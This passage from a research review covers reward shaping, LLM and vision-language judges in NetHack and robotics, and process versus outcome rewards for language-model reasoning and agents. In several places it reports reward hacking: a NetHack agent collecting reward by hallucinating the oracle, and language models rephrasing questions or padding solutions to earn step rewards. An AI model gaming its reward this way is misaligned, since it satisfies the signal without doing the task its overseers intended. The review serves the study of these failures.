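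Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the behaviour on its own. In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro also calls it wireheading, meaning that the agent obtains the reward signal without achieving what the signal stands for. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected solutions.

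Both rewards contributed to the failure. An agent could already earn the game's reward by hallucinating the oracle, but an agent trained on that reward alone never became capable enough to discover this. The judge's reward taught the agent to survive and fight. It also gave credit for messages that offered a corpse to eat, which may have helped the agent discover the trick. A shaping reward can therefore do harm even when the behaviour it encourages is reasonable, because it can make an agent capable enough to exploit a flaw in another reward.

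The wording of the prompt also mattered. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with almost the same meaning. For example, it asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With this prompt, agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. The two prompts led to similar results on the ordinary score. The likely reason is that many styles of play earn points but only a few lead to the oracle, so a small change in the rewards can determine which style the agent finds first.

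The researchers also corrected the check so that success no longer counted during a hallucination. This removed the trick itself, which the second prompt had only happened to steer agents away from. Agents trained with the original prompt and both rewards still reached the oracle, though less often than before.

More deliberate changes to the prompt had the intended effects. Telling Llama 2 to prefer agents that collect gold led to 106% more gold than a prompt without advice, and telling it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. But the combat reward also began to favour attacking the pet, which had been among the least preferred events under the original prompt.

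### Judging while the agent learns

Motif's labels all came from recordings made before training, although Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that collecting labels in advance led to poor results in Atari games. Making the recordings also required an agent that could already learn from a frequent reward. Zheng and colleagues removed this requirement with ONI, in which a language model labels messages from the agent's own games while the agent trains.

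The agent plays 480 games in parallel at tens of thousands of steps per second, much faster than a language model can read. ONI therefore sends messages to the model in the background, newest first, without pausing the games. In the simplest version, the model marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and ONI stores the answer in a table. The reward for a message is 1 if the table lists it as helpful and 0 otherwise, before the division by N(m)³. In a second version, a small network learns to predict the marks, so ONI can also reward messages the model hasn't seen. A third version uses comparisons, as Motif does.

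The version with yes-or-no predictions matched Motif on the score and on two tasks with rare rewards, but did somewhat worse on finding the oracle. Using comparisons instead brought no clear improvement. The simple table did nearly as well, probably because the same messages recur often early in the game. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the table did much worse, but the network did about as well as before.

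After two billion steps of training each, ONI's agents did far better than agents trained only on the game's reward on the three tasks where rewards were rare. The successful agents received both the game's reward and the judge's, so the result shows that adding the judge's reward helped, not that it could replace the game's. On the score task, where agents trained on the score alone already did reasonably well, the researchers claim no such advantage. They also trained some agents on the judge's reward alone, but measured their progress by gold, depth, experience and places explored, not by points.

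A small judge was also sufficient in these experiments. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version, whereas in 2023 larger versions of Llama 2 had trained more successful agents than smaller ones.

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested whether the judge could also replace the division by N(m)³. They showed it sequences of events instead of single events and asked it to avoid sequences with repetition. This worked about as well as counting when the judge labelled new play throughout training and the reward model received some of the history. Performance collapsed if either condition was missing. The reward model in the 2018 Atari experiments had the same weakness of limited history, since it received only four screens.

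The same study compared rewards from language-model judges with rewards designed by people on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot arms. The average result was 89.93 with the judges' rewards and 86.3 with the human-designed ones, which the researchers describe as comparable. The robot-arm result comes from a judge that they had first trained on descriptions of the task. Before that training, the judge's rewards led to success on one robot task only 15% of the time.

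The judges' rewards also behaved somewhat like value functions, which would help agents learn which actions to credit. As an agent improved, its value function agreed more closely with the judge's reward. In Wordle, the judge's reward agreed almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal player. In a small grid where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal, the judge's reward was high at both intermediate steps. An agent trained with this reward learned in a fraction of the time needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal. These results fit the previous section's idea that a good judge considers what a position is worth, although none of these tests used human judges.

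### Separate rewards for separate skills

Even with a good judge, one reward may not be enough for a task with many stages. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 judge five NetHack skills separately: exploring, going up, going down, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. The judge saw how the game had changed over 100 steps, including the player's level and depth, because messages alone didn't give enough context to tell the skills apart. Another language model wrote a program that decides when to use each skill.

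In one set of tests, agents had to reach three places in the dungeon. The researchers compared this system with agents that learned each task from a single judge's reward, as in Motif, and with agents that learned from the task's own reward and the score.

| Destination | Five skills and a program | Single reward from the judge | Task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
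| Delphi, where the oracle lives | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

The first column isn't an equal test of the rewards, because the program supplied a plan that the other agents had to learn for themselves. The other two columns are closer to equal, since each agent had to learn a whole task from a single reward signal. There, for two destinations, the judge's reward did better than the task's own reward and the score, but its success rates were low. Most of the improvement came from dividing the task into skills.

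Agents failed to learn most of the skills when they practised each one in separate games. When they used all the skills in the same game, they first learned simple ones, such as moving between levels, which let them reach the shops and altars where they could practise the rest.

### Judges that look at pictures

Few games describe events in text as NetHack does, so other researchers have used vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. Much of this work concerns robots. *VLP* (2025) trained a model to compare videos of robot arms according to a written instruction. Agents trained on its preferences succeeded 71% of the time on average, far more often than agents trained on other vision-language rewards. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), Google's Gemini compared short clips, and the policy learned directly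 from its choices. This method also outperformed earlier ways of getting rewards from such models.

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for how good a single image looks with a reward for whether the latest image shows progress over the previous one. The second reward resembles a change in potential because it distinguishes progress from regress. The combination did better than earlier vision-language rewards. These three results show which ways of using a vision-language judge work best, but not that any of its rewards trains a better agent than the task's own reward does with equal training.

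Some recent methods are designed to limit the damage from a judge's mistakes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies a model's preferences through the safe form of shaping from 1999, so a wrong preference can only slow learning. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) combines easily obtained labels from a vision-language model with a smaller number from a more reliable source, and uses the reliable labels to improve the model.

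Other papers have changed what the judge compares. *CoRe* (2026) uses videos because a single image shows little about movement, though comparing whole clips makes it harder to work out which moments deserved the reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, 2026) has the judge rank several outcomes at once. Its formula treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best outcome, then the best of those left, and so on. If three outcomes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.665 for the first choice times 0.731 for the second, or about 0.49. With two outcomes, this is the same as the 2017 formula. Katkuri found the rankings competitive with pairwise comparisons.

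Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, used vision-language models to extract human-defined rewards from recordings of video games. The games' own rewards are hard to obtain because reading them requires access to the game's software. An agent then learned from the recordings to play for a requested return. These early experiments aimed to supply a missing reward rather than to beat an existing one.

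A judge is useful only if it can recognize progress in the agent's task. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tested Motif's method with a judge, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, that had no information about the task. The judge's choices were based on a false assumption that the agent had to go to a particular place. A reward model trained on those choices predicted further ones correctly only 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, so its reward gave the agent nothing to learn from.

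## 2022 to 2026, and rewards for the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model that solves a maths problem in writing faces much the same difficulty as an agent in the ten-step corridor, because it writes a series of steps and an automatic checker can judge only the final answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next step is the action. Researchers can reward the model for a correct final answer (an *outcome reward*) or for each step of the solution (a *process reward*). Since 2022 they have argued about whether process rewards train a better problem solver, and the arguments closely resemble those about Enduro.

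### What one wrong step earns

In one word problem, a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 40 rolls singly and packs the rest into bags of 4, which sell for $3 each. The correct answer, the income from the bags, is $24. A model gets the second step wrong and answers $27.

| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | 0 | 1 |
| 72 − 40 = 36 rolls left | 0 | 0 |
| 36 ÷ 4 = 9 bags | 0 | 0 |
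| 9 × 3 = $27 | 0 | 0 |

The process column follows a rule from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). An annotator marks the first major mistake, and every step from that mistake on counts as incorrect. The last two steps get no reward even though their arithmetic is right, because they can't lead to the correct answer.

The outcome reward is zero for both the correct multiplication and the faulty subtraction, while the process reward scores them separately, so the model can learn which step to keep. But if the model maximised the sum of its step rewards, it could earn more by padding its solutions with true but useless statements, much as the bicycle earned reward by riding in circles.

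### Training the model or choosing its answer

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators provided 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. The researchers trained one reward model to predict these labels and another from final answers alone, treating every step of a solution as correct if the solution ended in the right answer.

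Here the step judgements did train the language model by reinforcement learning. The method, expert iteration, alternates between searching for good solutions and training the model to imitate them. In the process version, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the process reward model rated highest, and continued from there. Each step was its own episode, so the search looked no further ahead than TAMER did. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 complete solutions and kept the one the outcome reward model rated highest. A third version used no reward model in training and kept a solution chosen at random from those with the correct answer.

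All three versions started from a model already trained to imitate worked solutions. The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers, first when the model writes one solution, then when it writes 96 and either a majority vote or a reward model selects the answer.

| Training | One solution | Majority vote | Choice by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
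| Plus correct final answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Plus outcome reward model | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Plus process reward model | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

Human step labels had no clear advantage over outcome labels, and did worse with a single solution. However, training with either reward model produced a better solver than training with the correct answers directly. In 2017, some simulated robots had similarly done slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one.

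Uesato and colleagues think the outcome reward model had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, and with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step is probably easier for such a model than working out the answer. A network that learns to predict outcomes from partial solutions is also a kind of value function, so it can give feedback on intermediate steps without people having to judge them.

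The comparison has weaknesses. The process reward model was trained on few labels and started from the weights of the outcome reward model, so the two weren't independent. The version without a reward model kept a random correct solution, while the others kept the best of 96, so more careful selection may explain some of the difference.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to a harder set of competition problems called MATH. They used versions of GPT-4 and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the step judgements never trained the model that wrote the solutions. The process reward model only chose among finished solutions. It estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution.

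Answers chosen this way were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent school exams and maths contests, where each reward model chose among 100 solutions, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model trained on the same solutions and their large process reward model replaced the annotators. The models trained on step labels again did clearly better.

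This is good evidence that step labels train a better judge, but it doesn't test shaping. A judge of finished solutions can only pick out a correct one if the model has already written it. The model also has no chance to learn what the judge wrongly approves of, and that kind of learning ruined several of the Atari agents.

### Paying for a better chance of success

Both studies rewarded steps for being correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued for instead rewarding each step by the change it makes to the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving the baker's problem before it starts, 60% after the multiplication, 5% after the faulty subtraction (it might still notice the mistake), 2% after the third step and 0% at the end. The rewards for the four steps are then 0.1, −0.55, −0.03 and −0.02. These rewards are advantages,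 and advantages calculated from perfect play make an ideal shaping reward.

If a step's reward is its advantage, meaning how much it changes the chance of success, a step that only restates the question gets zero. If the reward were the chance of success itself, and a strong solver had a 95% chance, every restatement would get 0.95. When Setlur and colleagues used strong solvers' chances of success as the reward, the models they trained learned only to rephrase the question. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, later proved that rewarding the chance of success can make a much worse policy optimal, whereas rewarding advantages cannot, whichever policy they are computed from.

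Setlur and colleagues measure the chance of success of a second policy, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution from each point. Measuring the model's own chance would add nothing, because a policy-gradient method already estimates the model's advantages from the outcomes. A very strong prover succeeds from almost every point and a very weak one from almost none, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

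One way to get a suitable prover is to give the model several tries and count a success if any of them works. Say the model succeeds 20% of the time before a step, 30% after a good step and 10% after a bad one. With four tries, these chances become 59%, 76% and 34%, so the good step earns about 0.17 and the bad one about −0.25, instead of 0.1 and −0.1 with one try. With 100 tries, all three chances are practically 100%, so both steps earn almost nothing.

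The update credits each step with the final outcome plus a weighted reward for that step's own progress. If it also included the progress rewards of all later steps, these would telescope and add little information beyond the outcome. Counting only a step's own progress lets the method reward a good step in a failed solution. But it also loses the 1999 guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy, so inaccurate progress estimates from the prover can pull the model away from that policy.

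Setlur and colleagues added progress rewards to the outcome reward when training Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, and compared them with the same models trained on the outcome reward alone. The models with progress rewards were more than 7% more accurate and learned about six times as fast. They also solved more of the hard problems on which the original model had failed 256 times in a row. The researchers report that earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%.

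The smaller model was the best prover for both model sizes, even though the models in training soon overtook it. A model used to measure progress evidently doesn't have to be better at solving problems than the model being trained. But the sixfold gain is measured in training iterations, which leaves out the many attempts the prover had to make to produce data for the step-level reward model.

### The case for rewarding only the answer

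Three months later, a much larger model learned to reason without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training this model, R1-Zero, on rewards for correct answers and the right format. The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples several attempts at each question, here 16, and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

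The company's researchers had also tried process reward models, and they give three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process. Ibarz and colleagues had already seen reward hacking in Atari games when they froze the reward model.

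The researchers add that their failure doesn't show that step rewards can't work. Like Lightman and colleagues, they found process reward models good at ranking finished answers. Their discussion doesn't compare scores for the two kinds of reward, so R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards can be enough, but not that they are better than step rewards.

They were enough partly because success wasn't rare. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time will solve it at least once in 16 attempts about 93% of the time, so most groups of attempts at such a question include a correct answer to learn from. The company first tried smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they didn't improve meaningfully on AIME. The researchers attributed this to limited capacity, since the small models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

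Jia and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to doubt that step labels are necessary. They compare two records of the same attempts, one that gives the reward at every step and one that gives only the total. A learner with only the totals can fit a reward for each step so that the rewards in each attempt add up to its recorded total, then train on the fitted rewards. The 2017 reward model similarly divided judgements of whole clips among their steps.

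It is surprising that this works, because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within each attempt, with one step getting too much reward and a later one too little. But if many different attempts pass through the same state, the steps before and after it occur in many combinations, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

The theorem assumes that a fixed policy has already collected the record, and that the true reward is among the functions the learner considers. It also involves a coverage number C, the largest factor by which the policy under evaluation uses any action in any state more often than the recorded policy did. The error is then at most proportional to

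H^1.5 · √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps and n the number of attempts, leaving out a factor for the number of reward functions considered. To keep the same guarantee when the task becomes twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many attempts if C stays the same. That is a real cost, but far from an exponential one. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from limits of the learning algorithms. The Enduro results point the same way, since PPO and DQN learned from a score that taught A2C nothing.

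The result doesn't cover exploration, because C already includes the difficulty of finding a reward. If a coin-tosser made the record in the corridor, C for a perfect player is the average number of attempts the coin-tosser needs per success, which doubles with every added step. If the record contains no successes, the theorem offers no useful guarantee. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they study fixed data, whereas reward shaping aims to improve exploration, and they leave to future work the case where a learner gathers data as it goes.

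The theorem's step labels also differ from judgements of progress, because they are the task's true rewards, which add up to the outcome. In the corridor, the detailed record would show zero for every step before the prize, so the learner would learn no more from it than from the totals. A person who approved of the first correct move would add information missing from both records.

The theorem also suits written reasoning poorly. The state is the entire text so far, so two different solutions never reach the same state, and the first half of one can't be joined to the second half of the other. Jia and colleagues note that coverage must then hold for whole solutions, which can make C exponentially larger.

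### Long tasks, where most attempts fail

By 2026 researchers were training language models to work as agents on tasks with dozens of actions, such as repairing a company's database. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, says that outcome rewards become sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer, which has made credit assignment a central problem for the field. The survey counts 130 papers on reinforcement learning in its training category alone.

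Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate how often GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts. If all the attempts fail, every attempt's reward equals the group's average and the update is zero. In groups of eight, this happens 66% of the time when each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and 92% of the time when the chance is 1%.

Their remedy is a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. They generate each task from a hidden, correct version of the finished work, so a program can check the agent's files after every turn without a human or a learned judge. An attempt earns 1 if it passes the final check, plus 0.25 times its last progress score. In one group of eight attempts to build a data warehouse, none passed. Two agents submitted incomplete work, five ran out of space for text, and one finished the warehouse but never submitted it. The progress score ranks these attempts,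 whereas an outcome reward gives them all zero.

Hu and colleagues knowingly depart from the safe form of shaping. That form would make no difference to GRPO because, like REINFORCE, GRPO uses only an attempt's total reward. With their reward, however, a policy can earn more from partial work than from occasional success. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.125 on average, while one that never passes but always gets 80% of the way earns 0.2.

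After this training, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 65% more of the tasks in one benchmark within five attempts than it had before any of the training. That comparison doesn't show how much the progress score contributed to the gain.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) compares intermediate rewards with outcome rewards, and provides the strongest recent result in favour of intermediate rewards. Each training problem comes with a reference solution, from which a language model can extract the intermediate results. The model being trained gets a reward for each segment of its text that reaches a new intermediate result. If it reaches a later result by another route, it also gets credit for the earlier results that lead to it, and a correct final answer gets full credit. The best policies are therefore the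 same as under the outcome reward, as long as some policy can always solve the problem.

The researchers also calculate an update's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of its useful part relative to its noise. Suppose a solution needs n intermediate results, and the model reaches each with probability p once it has the ones before. With an outcome reward, the ratio shrinks like p^(n/2), so the number of attempts needed grows like 1/pⁿ. For p = 1/2, that number doubles with every added result, as in the corridor. If the reward for the whole attempt is the fraction of results it reached, the ratio shrinks only like 1/√n. If each segment earns its own reward, the ratio shrinks no faster than 1/log n, under the theorem's assumptions. Most of the gain therefore comes from giving partial credit, and a further part comes from giving it to the right segment.

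Experiments on chains of arithmetic puzzles and matrix operations agreed with this. As the chains grew, GRPO with an outcome reward needed exponentially more attempts, and the advantage of segment rewards widened. On maths problems that the model almost never solved, outcome rewards produced no progress, while segment rewards improved its success rate when it was allowed to write more. But the segment rewards used a worked solution to every problem, whereas the outcome reward used only the answer. The experiment therefore shows the combined value of having that extra information and rewarding the model earlier.

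*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) avoids this objection by deriving its step rewards from outcomes alone. The method rewards an agent for situations and actions typical of its successful attempts. Robot policies learned about twice as fast this way as with the outcome reward, though the result may not carry over to written reasoning.

Where no reference solution exists, a learned judge can rate each turn. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the judge's average rating to the outcome reward, and cites a study in which such a combination consistently beat outcome rewards on coding, text games and using graphical interfaces. *RLVP* (2026), however, describes most learned step rewards as fragile once a model trains hard against them, and cites a case in which simple rewards for each turn made an agent worse.

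The best evidence that outcome rewards nearly suffice is a controlled comparison in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The agents planned trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants, and succeeded only if the plan met every constraint, such as the budget. One group earned a reward only for complete success. Another earned partial credit for each constraint the finished plan met, and a third moved from partial credit to the success reward during training. All three groups otherwise used the same models, training data and settings. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

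| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Success reward only | Partial credit | Partial credit, then success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a success reward alone is suboptimal, because at each model size some other reward did better. But that reward varied with model size, and with 1,000 requests most of the differences in performance are small enough to be chance. Partial credit by itself never gained more than two points. It was also given only after the plan was finished, so the experiment didn't test rewards for individual steps.

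Before reinforcement learning began, Wu and colleagues trained the models to imitate about 1,200 successful attempts by a stronger model. Without this training, the models succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, so a success reward would have given them almost nothing to learn from. After it, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 44% of the time for the smallest model and 83% for the largest, if all requests were equally hard. The examples had largely solved the exploration problem, as the human recording did for Salimans and Chen in Montezuma's Revenge, which left much less for partial credit to improve.
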